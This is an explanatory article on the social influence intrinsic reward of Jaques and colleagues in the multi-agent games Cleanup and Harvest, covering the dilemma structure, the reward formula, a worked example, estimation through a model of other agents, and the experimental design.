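# Rewarding learning agents for influencing each other in social dilemma games

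## What problem do Cleanup and Harvest pose for learning agents?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same world, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Agents that each maximise their own reward often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding terms to each agent's reward. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) at MIT, DeepMind and Princeton proposed a new term that rewards an agent for changing what other agents do. They tested it in two small video games, Cleanup and Harvest, which came from earlier DeepMind work on why selfish learners fail to cooperate.

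### Several learners in one world

A policy is an agent's rule for assigning a probability to each available action, given what the agent currently sees. In the Cleanup and Harvest experiments, the policy is a neural network that takes in an image. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. Future rewards also count, but Jaques and colleagues discounted them by a factor of 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an apple now.

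Each agent has its own network and reward, and sees only part of the world. In the original DeepMind set-up, an agent sees a window of 15 by 15 cells and has eight to ten actions for moving, turning and firing a beam.

Each agent in effect treats the others as part of its environment. As Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, one player's learning therefore makes the environment non-stationary for another, so the same action stops having the same results. Suppose an agent learns to wait among the apple trees because, at that stage of training, two others happen to be doing the work that makes apples grow. If those two also learn to wait, waiting earns nothing, and the agent has to unlearn behavior that was correct when it learned it.

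### The rules of the two games

Both games put five agents on a grid, typically for 1,000 steps. An apple is worth 1 to the agent that eats it, and there is no other way to earn. Every agent also carries a fining beam, which takes 50 from an agent it hits and costs the user 1. (Jaques and colleagues describe the 1 as the price of firing; the DeepMind group's own rules waive it for a miss.)

In Cleanup the apples grow in an orchard, and a river lies some distance away. Waste builds up in the river at random. The more waste, the more slowly apples grow, and above a threshold none grow at all. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but only by leaving the orchard, and cleaning itself earns nothing. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, give the growth rule for their version as

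chance of regrowth per step = 0.03 × (0.32 − f) / 0.32

where f is the polluted fraction of the river. A spotless river gives 0.03, a river 16% covered gives half that, and at 32% growth stops. Training episodes begin with the river already past saturation, so nobody eats until somebody has cleaned.

Harvest has no river, and an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set the probabilities of regrowth as follows. The last column is simple arithmetic that assumes the neighbouring apples stay where they are.

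| Apples within two cells | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

Thinning a dense patch therefore costs little. Eating the last apple in a patch destroys it for the rest of the episode.

Researchers still use both games, though not always with these rules. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps the original fine but, in one experiment, makes the cleaning beam fail half the time. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a study of policies written by language models, deducts 1 from an agent's reward for using the cleaning beam. Other versions replace the fine with a beam that removes the target from play for a while. As a result, scores from different papers are rarely on the same scale.

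### When a game counts as a social dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the textbook social dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, both get R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets T = 4 and the partner gets S = 0. A two-player game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S and there is a motive to defect. The motive can be greed (T > R, so exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one), fear (P > S, so defecting is the safer reply to a defector) or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

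A game of 1,000 steps has no single "cooperate" action, and a step to the left is neither generous nor selfish. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. They use cut-offs on a measure such as aggressiveness to class some policies as cooperative and others as defecting. Policies between the cut-offs belong to neither class, because cooperativeness comes in degrees. They then play the classed policies against each other and enter the average long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. If the table satisfies the inequalities above, the game is a *sequential social dilemma*.

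With five players the table becomes unwieldy, and Hughes and colleagues replaced it in 2018 with a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Write C(n) for the average payoff of a player that cooperates while n of the others do, and D(n) for the payoff of a player that defects in the same company. The diagram plots both curves against n. For five players the conditions are:

- C(4) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
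- C(4) > C(0): cooperating in good company beats cooperating alone.
- D(n) > C(n) when n is small (fear), when n is large (greed), or both.

In the diagram, each player gains by defecting wherever the defection curve lies above the cooperation curve. If payoffs are also higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, this defection hurts the group.

Nobody can write a cooperative policy for Harvest by hand, so Hughes and colleagues altered the games to draw the curves. In Harvest, they forced some agents to cooperate by preventing them from picking where apples were sparse. In Cleanup, they removed the cleaning beam from some agents and gave the others a small share in the group's reward. Both games came out as dilemmas, but the diagrams depend on these manufactured policies, so independent checks are worth having.

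In 2025 Hughes and colleagues reported on 120 people who played Cleanup in groups of five, an experiment first described in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021). They counted anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode as a cooperator and compared how many apples cooperators and defectors ate. Players averaged 372.2 apples when everyone in the group met that threshold and 109.6 when nobody did. A lone defector among four cooperators ate 465.5, which shows greed and confirms the dilemma. The results did not show fear, because a lone cooperator among four defectors ate 150.0, more than players ate in groups with no cooperators. The labels are coarse, since a "defector" may have cleaned for 75 steps, and the players chose their own roles, but a second test gave a consistent result: people who cleaned more than their group's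 average ate less than its average, while groups that cleaned more ate more.

The same participants cooperated more when they could recognise one another and see who had cleaned. Their groups earned 1,227 points on average, compared with 982 when everyone looked alike. According to the 2025 paper, the influence reward probably won't reproduce this effect because it doesn't explicitly account for players' identities.

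The other check comes from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine environments in which agents train at least 50 times faster than in the older software. Its diagrams use cooperators from groups trained on a common reward and defectors from groups trained on individual reward. Cleanup again shows greed, and apples grow only if at least three agents clean. Harvest shows fear, because an agent does better to hold back if all the others do, but to join in if some of them strip the patches. In the open version of the map, a single defector does severe damage because it eats the last apple in each patch.

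This difference matters for any proposed remedy. In Harvest, on this evidence, agents would have no reason to overharvest if they could count on each other's restraint, but in Cleanup the temptation to defect is strongest when the others are cooperating.

### Why selfish learners fail

An untrained agent in Cleanup acts at random, and at the start of an episode none of its actions earn a reward. If it happens to clear some waste, apples appear later and elsewhere, and whoever is in the orchard eats them. The learning algorithm has to connect firing a beam at the river with a reward that arrives many steps later, if at all, while the link between standing in the orchard and eating is immediate. So even an agent that would earn more reward in the long run by cleaning has trouble learning this, and once others clean, it has good reason to stop. When Guo and colleagues trained purely selfish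 agents in Cleanup with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the agents' average return was 0.

In Harvest, by contrast, beginners wander about and eat slowly, which happens to be sustainable. As they improve they eat faster, because the eater gains from each apple while everyone shares the loss of regrowth. An agent that spares an apple mostly benefits its neighbours. *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work on a version of Harvest with a time-out beam, in which agents first explore, then cause a collapse by overharvesting, then partially recover. The recovery occurs because agents learn to knock rivals out of play, leaving few enough to harvest without exhausting the trees, rather than because they learn restraint. A rise in the group's total reward is therefore weak evidence of cooperation unless one also looks at how the agents achieved it.

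In October 2026, Guo, Fang and colleagues tested in *OpenSocialJax* whether these failures were due to the crude learners of 2018, which began with no knowledge and improved only by trial and error. They used eight large language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, and did not train them on the games. The models read a text description of what their agent could see, chose an action, and kept notes across five trials of up to 400 steps. The researchers also made both games harder by adding hidden rules that the models had to work out, such as which combination of tools removes which kind of waste.

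No model fully resolved either dilemma. In teams of five copies of one model, fewer and fewer agents cleaned over the trials for nearly every model. One agent wrote in its notes that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". In the extended Harvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly inferred that it should wait for apples to regrow, and it kept the orchard alive longest. But from the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that waiting was not worthwhile because others would take the apples.

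The researchers then mixed five different models in one team. In Cleanup the Claude agent went on cleaning and the team's river stayed productive. The agent earned far less than it had among its own copies, while the models that cleaned least gained most. In Harvest its restraint did not protect the orchard, and it stopped holding back. These results fit the Schelling diagrams well, because a minority can provide a public good even though it earns less by doing so, but one restrained harvester cannot save an orchard from four greedy ones. The exact rankings deserve little weight because each model had only three hidden-rule configurations. Still, the pattern makes it hard to blame the dilemmas on a failure to understand the game, since several of the agents understood it and concluded that they should act selfishly.

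### Adding to the reward

An obvious fix is to give every agent the group's total reward. This helps, but a well-known problem is that an agent then receives reward whether or not it contributed, and the learning algorithm cannot easily identify which of the agent's actions mattered. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues got an average return of 970 in Cleanup when all agents shared one reward equally, and 1,780 when an agent got half as much reward for a neighbour's apple as for its own. The DeepMind researchers also wanted to know how individuals with their own interests come to cooperate, and fully shared reward removes that question.

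Their alternative was an *intrinsic reward*, which the designer adds to the reward the game gives an agent, without changing the game's rules. A common example is curiosity, which rewards an agent for encountering something it could not predict. Another is *empowerment*, which rewards an agent for control over its surroundings, measured as the mutual information between its actions and the later state of the world (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average). Jaques and colleagues call their influence reward a social form of empowerment because it concerns control over another agent's actions.

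Before that proposal, the leading intrinsic reward for Cleanup and Harvest was *inequity aversion*. Hughes and colleagues took it from a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had built to explain why people in laboratory games turn down unequal deals. Agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the reward from the game, N the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents j. The first penalty applies when others are ahead and the second when the agent itself is ahead; the paper compares them to envy and guilt. The e terms are running totals of each agent's reward in which older apples gradually fade. Without them the comparison would make no sense, since two agents seldom eat on the same step.

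Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. With the best settings in the paper, α = 5 and β = 0.05, the leader loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 per step if it has only the guilt penalty. If the others have only the envy penalty, each loses 5 × 8/4 = 10 per step.

Guilt helps in Cleanup because a well-fed agent can shrink its penalty most quickly by cleaning, which makes apples for the others to eat. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to clean consistently. In Harvest, an envious agent uses the fining beam on whoever is pulling ahead, which tends to be whoever is overharvesting, and one such agent in five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Both effects seem to depend on timing, since the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. This supports their view that inequity aversion acts as an early warning, so the agent doesn't have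 to learn a long chain of cause and effect.

The method has drawbacks. In Harvest, envious agents' fines use up a large part of the group's earnings. In Cleanup, guilty agents are easy to exploit, so the method works only if nearly all agents are guilty. The designer also has to know which penalty suits which game.

Jaques and colleagues objected instead that an agent can compute either penalty only if it knows every other agent's running total at every step, information that Hughes and colleagues gave it directly. In these two games, an agent could get some of this information by counting the apples that a visible neighbour eats, but much of the map is out of view. Outside a simulation, one developer's agent would seldom have access to the reward of another's. Jaques and colleagues wanted an intrinsic reward that doesn't need this information, and in the last of their three experiments each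 agent computes its own intrinsic reward from what it sees the others do.

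## How is the influence reward computed?

The influence reward depends on how an agent's actions change another agent's behaviour, so computing it requires the other agent's action probabilities but not its rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues introduced the formula for two agents in *Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL* (2018), an early version of the paper. Jaques and colleagues presented the finished method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019.

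### The formula

At each step, agent k learns from the total reward

r = αe + βc

where e is the reward from the game (apples eaten, less the cost of fines), c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the designer chooses. The influence reward is a sum over the other agents j that k can influence:

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, zⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | zⱼ) ]

Here aₖ is the action that k took and aⱼ is the action of agent j. The symbol zⱼ stands for everything else that j's decision depends on, namely what j currently sees and what its memory contains. (The memory is an LSTM, a network layer that carries information from one step to the next.)

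The first distribution in the brackets is the *conditional policy*: the probabilities of j's actions, given what k did. The second is the *marginal policy*, an average over everything k might have done:

p(aⱼ | zⱼ) = Σₐ p(aⱼ | a, zⱼ) · p(a | zⱼ)

The sum runs over all of k's possible actions a, including the one it took, and each counts in proportion to how likely it was. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

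D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

In the first of their three experiments, Jaques and colleagues had a central program that could run every agent's network. For one influencer and one influencee, the program does the following at each step:

1. It lets the influencer choose an action and feeds that action to the influencee's network as an extra input. The network's output is the conditional policy.
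2. It runs the influencee's network again for each action the influencer could have taken instead, changing only that one input.
3. It averages all these policies, weighted by how likely each of the influencer's actions was. The result is the marginal policy.
4. It computes the KL divergence of the conditional policy from the marginal policy and adds it, times β, to the influencer's reward.

The agents never play out the substitute actions. Evaluating each one takes one extra run of the influencee's network.

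### A worked example

Suppose the influencee goes up with probability 0.9 if the influencer moves and 0.2 if it stays, and otherwise goes down. Suppose also that the influencer moves half the time. The marginal probability of going up is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the influencer moves, it earns

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.293 nats

and if it stays, it earns

0.2 · ln(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.258 nats

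which makes an average of 0.275. The table repeats the calculation for influencers that move more or less often. The influencee is the same in every row.

| How often the influencer moves | Marginal chance of "up" | Reward for moving | Reward for staying | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.90 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.83 | 0.020 | 0.954 | 0.113 |
| Half the time | 0.55 | 0.293 | 0.258 | 0.275 |
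| 1 time in 10 | 0.27 | 0.885 | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.207 | 1.116 | 0.0002 | 0.011 |

An act earns the most when it is rare and the influencee responds to it strongly. If the influencer moves one time in ten and otherwise stays, the marginal policy consists mostly of the influencee's response to staying. Staying therefore earns almost nothing, while moving earns much more if the influencee responds to it very differently. An act that the influencer takes with probability p can earn at most ln(1/p) from each influencee, which is 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and 2.3 nats when p is 0.1. It earns this maximum only if no other act would ever produce the same response.

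In the top row, an influencer that always moves gets no reward, even though the influencee would behave very differently if the influencer stayed. This matters in a game like Cleanup, where an agent that cleaned the river on every step, whatever it saw, would get no influence reward for cleaning, even if all the other agents arranged their behaviour around it. An influencer also gets no reward if the influencee ignores it, because the influencee's conditional policies are then all the same.

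The reward is never negative, and it does not depend on the direction in which the influenced agent's behaviour shifts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that an agent earns it whether or not the influence benefits either agent.

The weight β determines how many apples a nat is worth. Jaques and colleagues chose β by random search, separately for each game and experiment, and raised it gradually to its final value during training. In their third experiment, the best runs used a β of 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest. At those weights, an act that earned 0.885 nats would be worth about half an apple in Cleanup and more than two in Harvest.

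### Why the average reward is mutual information

It takes only a few lines to show that the influence reward is, on average, the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Fix the situation z and average the reward over the influencer's actions, each weighted by its probability:

Σₐₖ p(aₖ | z) · Σₐⱼ p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) · ln[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) / p(aⱼ | z) ]

The product p(aₖ | z) · p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) is the probability that the two agents take this pair of actions, p(aₖ, aⱼ | z). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(aₖ | z) gives

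Σ p(aₖ, aⱼ | z) · ln[ p(aₖ, aⱼ | z) / ( p(aₖ | z) · p(aⱼ | z) ) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions. This is the definition of the mutual information between the two actions, given z.

In the example, when the influencer moves half the time, an observer who doesn't know the influencer's action has 0.688 nats of uncertainty (entropy) about whether the influencee will go up. Knowing the action reduces the average uncertainty to 0.413 nats. The difference of 0.275 nats matches the average reward in the table.

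Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either agent's action. An influencer can therefore earn a high average influence reward only if it varies its actions and the influencee's actions depend on that variation. Because the learning algorithm counts future rewards as well as immediate ones, it also encourages the influencer to seek out situations in which the influencee's next action depends on the influencer's.

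Jaques and colleagues reward the influencer for the single act it took, not for the average over its possible acts. They believe, but do not claim to have measured, that this helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which action deserves the credit for a reward. If the influencer moves one time in ten, the average is 0.100 whether it has just moved or just stayed, so the learning algorithm cannot use it to tell which action to encourage. The single-act reward is 0.885 for moving and 0.013 for staying. Jaques and colleagues also note that the average, which is the mutual information, has the same value in both directions, whereas they wanted to reward one agent's effect on another.

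Using the single-act reward loses little in principle, because it still steers the influencer towards high mutual information as long as the influencee's policy stays the same. When moving is rare, it earns more than staying, so training makes it more frequent, which reduces what it earns. The two acts earn the same amount, about 0.276 nats, when the influencer moves about 52% of the time, and the mutual information peaks at exactly that point. The same match occurs with other numbers because the slope of the mutual information with respect to the probability of an act equals that act's KL divergence minus a constant, and the constant drops out because the probabilities must add up to 1.

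The influencee also learns during training, so its policy keeps changing. In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Jaques and colleagues call the influence reward equivalent to rewarding mutual information. They qualify this in the supplementary material, where they say that the two agree in expectation, but that whether a trained policy comes to approximate the mutual information depends on the learning dynamics.

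The result also depends on the weights in the marginal policy, which have to match how often the influencer takes each action. If the program instead gave every alternative the same weight and left out the action the agent took, then in the two-action example it would compare the reply to moving directly with the reply to staying. The reward would be 1.146 nats for moving and 1.363 for staying, no matter how often the influencer did either. Rare actions would no longer earn a larger reward for being rare, the equality with mutual information would no longer hold, and even a completely predictable influencer would earn a reward.

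As written, the weights p(a | zⱼ) are the probabilities of the influencer's actions given what the *influencee* sees and remembers. But the influencer chooses its action from its own view, and a program that computes the reward has access to the influencer's own policy. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a related influence reward, averages over an agent's actions under that agent's current policy.

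The difference appears when the influencer has information that the influencee lacks. For example, an influencer might always move when it sees apples and always stay when it sees none, while the influencee cannot see the orchard. If apples are there half the time, then from the influencee's point of view the influencer moves with probability 0.5, and the rewards are 0.293 and 0.258 as before. Under the influencer's own policy, however, the action it takes always has probability 1, so it gets no reward for a perfectly reliable signal. In practice the policies seldom become so certain, partly because Jaques and colleagues gave their agents a small reward for keeping some randomness in their choices. Still, with weights from the influencer's own policy, the reward is higher for acts that remain somewhat unpredictable even to someone who sees everything the influencer sees.

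### Other ways to measure the shift

Jaques and colleagues tried several replacements for the KL divergence. One was *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

PMI = ln[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) / p(aⱼ | z) ]

This measure uses only the action the influencee took, while the KL divergence averages over all the actions it might have taken. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) had proposed a measure of the same form, *local information flow*, to attribute an effect to a single event.

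Unlike the KL divergence, PMI can be negative. Suppose the influencer in the example moves half the time. When it moves and the influencee goes up, its reward is ln(0.9/0.55) = 0.492. When it moves and the influencee goes down, its reward is −1.504. These rewards still average 0.293, so the long-run incentive is unchanged, but the reward for a single move now has a standard deviation of about 0.6, twice its mean. A learner needs more experience to average out that noise. PMI is simpler to calculate, however, because the program needs the probability of only one of the influencee's actions under each alternative.

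Another replacement was the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, or JSD. It takes the midpoint m of the two distributions and averages the KL divergence of each from it:

JSD(p, q) = ½ · D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · D_KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

JSD is symmetric in the two distributions. It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a very rare act cannot earn an enormous reward. In the example, when the influencer moves half the time, moving earns about 0.082 and staying about 0.067. When it moves one time in ten, moving earns about 0.224 and staying about 0.003. The rare act still earns far more than the common one, but the average reward no longer equals the mutual information.

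Jaques and colleagues report that the influence reward is robust to the choice of measure, which was one of the settings they varied in their random search. In the first experiment, which tested the basic version of the method, the best runs used JSD in Cleanup and PMI in Harvest. The best runs in the other two experiments used the KL divergence, the measure readers usually associate with the method. These results don't show that JSD or PMI is better, since the search varied several settings at once.

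### What the calculation holds fixed

The reward is meant to measure the influencer's causal effect on the influencee, but two agents' actions can be correlated without either agent affecting the other. Suppose an apple appears between them and both turn towards it. The influencer's turn predicts the influencee's turn but doesn't cause it. Causal inference researchers call the apple a confounder, and they call the route from one agent's action back to the apple and on to the other agent's action a *back-door path*.

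In the basic version, Jaques and colleagues close this path by holding the influencee's view and memory fixed. The apple is in view when the program computes the conditional policy and stays there for every substitute action, so any difference between the resulting policies must come from the change of action. Memory has to stay fixed too, because it could carry traces of earlier events that affected both agents. This is easy when the researchers built the influencee's network and can record its inputs.

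Lizier and Prokopenko give an example of the opposite mismatch, where one thing affects another but barely helps to predict it. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells that all update by one fixed rule based on their own state and their neighbours' states. In one automaton, rule 54, much of the row settles into a repeating background pattern. A cell's past there is enough to predict its next state, so knowing a neighbour's state adds almost nothing to the prediction, but changing the neighbour's state would still change the cell. Averaged over the whole automaton, the predictive measure was 0.08 bits and the causal measure was 0.52 bits. Relying on observed correlations would miss most of the cause and effect in this system, which is why the influence calculation changes the input instead.

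The basic version needs an artificial order of play to keep its comparison clean. Within a step, the influencer must act first, and the influencee must receive its action before choosing. If each agent's action depended on the other's within the same step, the calculation would be circular. With more than two agents, Jaques and colleagues split them into two separate groups. All the influencers act before any influencee, and influencees cannot influence anyone. Among five agents there can be one to four influencers, and the best runs had one in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

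The influencee receives the influencer's action as a direct input, so it can respond even when it cannot see the influencer, and the influencer is rewarded for that response too. Jaques and colleagues also tried giving the influencee the same reward. The best Cleanup run of the basic version did this, so its agents had an incentive to be influenced as well as to influence. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) similarly gives each of two agents one reward for influencing the other and another for being open to its influence.

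Several influencers can also hide each other's effects. Suppose the influencee goes up with probability 0.9 if at least one of two influencers moves, and both move. If the program changes one influencer's move while holding the other's fixed, the probability stays the same, so neither influencer earns a reward, although together they changed the influencee's behaviour. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with a similar problem by processing simultaneous actions one at a time. They measure how each action changes the policies of the agents not yet processed, and average over the possible orders. In the example, the influencer processed first would get the credit, so the two would share it after averaging. Selmonaj and colleagues use the method to explain the behaviour of agents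 that are already trained. Using it as a reward would take a lot of computation, since the number of orders grows very fast with the number of agents.

### In what sense the reward is counterfactual

Jaques and colleagues call their calculation counterfactual. It keeps what they recorded about a particular moment but replaces an action that happened with one that didn't. They contrast this with an intervention, which in their usage estimates an effect in general rather than in a specific situation.

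Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define counterfactual questions differently, using a three-level hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational question is about what seeing one thing reveals about another. An interventional question is about what will happen if one does something, for example whether braking hard will avoid an accident. A counterfactual question looks back at an action and its result and is about what would have happened otherwise, for example whether braking prevented the accident.

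By this standard the influence reward is interventional. The calculation uses what the influencee saw and remembered *before* it acted but, with the KL divergence, not what it then did. Suppose the influencer moved and the influencee went up, and we want the probability that the influencee would also have gone up if the influencer had stayed. Under the influencee's policy, the probability of going up when the influencer stays is 0.2, but that is for a fresh random draw, and here the draw has already come out as "up". The action probabilities alone only narrow the answer to between 0.11 and 0.22, and the exact value depends on how the same draw would have turned out if the influencer had stayed.

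*Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also measures causal effects as KL divergences between policies. It places a policy learned through interaction on the interventional level but calls the altered policy "counterfactual", so the loose usage is common. Jaques and colleagues describe their own counterfactual as a simple case. It needs no *abduction*, which means inferring hidden conditions from what happened, because they record every input to the influencee's network.

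The looser sense is good enough for training, which depends on which actions tend to shift the influencee's behaviour in a given situation. The outcome of a single random draw adds nothing to that. The distinction would matter more if someone used the same number to decide whether one agent was responsible for what another did on a particular occasion.

### Estimating influence with a model of other agents

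Outside a laboratory, a central program could rarely run every agent's network. In their third experiment, Jaques and colleagues therefore gave each agent a *model of other agents* (MOA), an additional network that predicts what the others will do next. The agent computes its own influence reward using these predictions instead of the others' real policies.

The MOA shares the first layer of the agent's network, which processes the image, but has its own later layers and memory. It takes the agent's view and the actions all agents have just taken as input, and outputs a probability for each possible next action of each other agent. It is trained by supervised learning. After each step, the agent sees what the others did and adjusts the MOA to make those actions more probable. The cross-entropy loss is −ln of the probability that the MOA gave to the action that followed. The loss is 0.105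 if that probability was 0.9, and 1.609 if it was 0.2.

To compute its reward, the agent runs the MOA with the action it took and then with each alternative, while keeping its view and the others' actions the same. It then averages the predictions, takes the KL divergence for each other agent and adds up the results, as before.

The timing differs, however. In the basic version, the influencer's action at step t affects the influencee's action at the same step. With the MOA, all agents act at once and the effect appears at step t + 1. This removes the need for a fixed order, so every agent can influence every other and also be influenced. (In their second experiment, Jaques and colleagues used the same one-step delay to reward influence through messages.)

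An agent can now influence another in two ways. The agents still receive each other's previous actions as input, so one agent can react directly to another's action. The action may also change the world, for example when an agent eats an apple that its neighbour was heading for. The MOA has to learn both how an action changes the game and how the other agent responds to the new situation. That response depends on the other agent's view and memory, neither of which the MOA can access.

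The reward still covers influence only one step ahead. If an agent cleans the river and a neighbour leaves for the orchard 50 steps later because apples have grown, the agent gets no influence reward for that departure. *MAGIC* (2026) extends the comparison over several steps. It uses a learned model to simulate the game from the real action and from a substitute, then compares where the teammates end up.

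The influencer must also handle confounding differently, because it cannot hold the influencee's view and memory fixed, but it can condition on its own. Its action depends only on what it sees and remembers, so once the MOA takes both into account, the action should give no further information about anything else that might affect the influencee. If the influencer can see the apple that attracts both agents, the MOA can learn that the influencee turns towards apples whether or not the influencer does.

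Whether the MOA learns this depends on the data. If the influencer has always turned towards apples, the data contain no examples of how the influencee responds when the influencer turns elsewhere, so the MOA's prediction for that case is unreliable. More generally, Lizier and Prokopenko state that one can recover the effects of interventions from observation alone only if all the relevant combinations of events occur. The basic version avoids this problem because the program can run the influencee's real network on any input.

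This weakness matters most for rare acts, which can earn the largest rewards but give the MOA the fewest examples to learn from. Suppose the influencer moves one time in a hundred and the influencee ignores it, going up with probability 0.2 either way. If a few coincidences lead the MOA to predict 0.9 after a move, the influencer will receive a reward of 1.116 nats for an effect that doesn't exist. It will then move more often, which gives the MOA the examples it needs to correct the mistake. The error may therefore be temporary, but it adds noise to training in the meantime. *Wanting to be Understood* describes the same kind of problem with an influence reward calculated from counts of past events. That reward was so sensitive to low counts that the method adds imaginary observations to the table of counts to stabilize it.

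Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate MOA makes the reward noisy, so they reward an agent only for influencing agents within its field of view, where its predictions are more accurate. In the best runs, they also trained the MOA only on the actions of visible agents and gave its prediction errors a large weight in training: 15.0 in Cleanup and 10.9 in Harvest. Control agents, which had the same extra network but no influence reward, did best with weights of 1.3 and 1.7, respectively. Accurate predictions may matter more when a reward depends on them, but the weights came from a random search over several settings, which is weak evidence for this.

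Because of the field-of-view rule, an agent can earn influence reward only when it is near others, so it has a reason to stay close to them regardless of what it does there. Jaques and colleagues recognise this and consider it acceptable because people also seek each other's company. However, they also cite a warning from earlier work by Guckelsberger and colleagues, who built video-game opponents that maximised the mutual information between their own actions and the player's future state. Those opponents tended to stay near the player. In Cleanup, the river and the orchard are far apart, so an incentive to stay close could interfere with the division of labour that the game requires.

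## Did rewarding influence raise collective reward in the original experiments?

In all three experiments by Jaques and colleagues, groups trained with the influence reward earned a higher collective reward than groups trained without it, in both Cleanup and Harvest. Collective reward is the sum of what the five agents earned from the game, excluding the influence reward, so agents could not raise it simply by influencing each other more. The gain over ordinary A3C agents ranged from about a fifth to more than fourfold. It is less clear how much of this gain came from the influence reward itself. In Harvest, a high total can also arise without any restraint, so the gain there does not necessarily show that agents learned to hold back.

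### Training and tuning

The agents' networks were small: one image-processing layer with six filters, two layers of 32 units each, and a memory of 128 cells.

The learning algorithm was A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second output of the network that predicts how much reward the agent will collect from that point on. The algorithm evaluates each action by whether it leads to more reward than the critic predicted. "Asynchronous" means that many copies of the game run in parallel and all contribute to the same agent's learning. In the inequity aversion experiments, Hughes and colleagues ran 24 copies of each agent.

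Jaques and colleagues trained their groups for 300 million steps, or about 300,000 episodes. In the MOA experiment they trained for 500 million steps to give the agents time to learn to predict each other. The gradual increase in β, the weight of the influence reward, took between 20 and 350 million steps. In the best runs of the basic version it seems to have taken 140 million steps, almost half of training. The influence groups could therefore improve more slowly at first, so the fair comparison is between final scores.

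Jaques and colleagues chose the remaining settings by random search, trying many random combinations and keeping the one that worked best. For every model, the search covered the learning rate and the size of the *entropy bonus*, a small reward for randomness. They then reported each model's results with its best combination, averaged over five seeds.

Jaques and colleagues plot a 99.5% confidence interval around each average, which is stricter than the usual 95%. An interval based only on the averages of five runs would extend about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, so a clear gap between two such intervals would be strong evidence of a difference. However, they computed their intervals within a sliding window of 200 steps along the training curve. Neighbouring points from the same run tend to be alike, so if the calculation treated them as separate observations, the intervals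 are narrower than five runs can justify. They do not specify whether it did.

### What each control rules out

Besides the influence reward, an influence agent needs inputs or network parts that a plain A3C agent lacks. Each experiment therefore included an *ablation*, a version of the same system without the influence reward.

In the basic version, seeing the influencer's action could help an influencee even without an influence reward. For example, an agent that knows its neighbour is heading for an apple can avoid a wasted trip. The control agents received the same information but no influence reward. They did better than plain A3C agents, but the influence groups eventually overtook them in both games.

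In the message experiment, every agent sends one symbol per step from a small set, and all the others see it on the next step. A separate output of the network chooses the symbol, and only this output learns from the influence reward, which depends on how much the symbol changes what the others do next. The output that chooses the agent's moves learns only from the game's reward of apples and fines, so any gain from the influence reward has to come through the messages. The control agents have the same channel, but their symbol output learns only from the game's reward.

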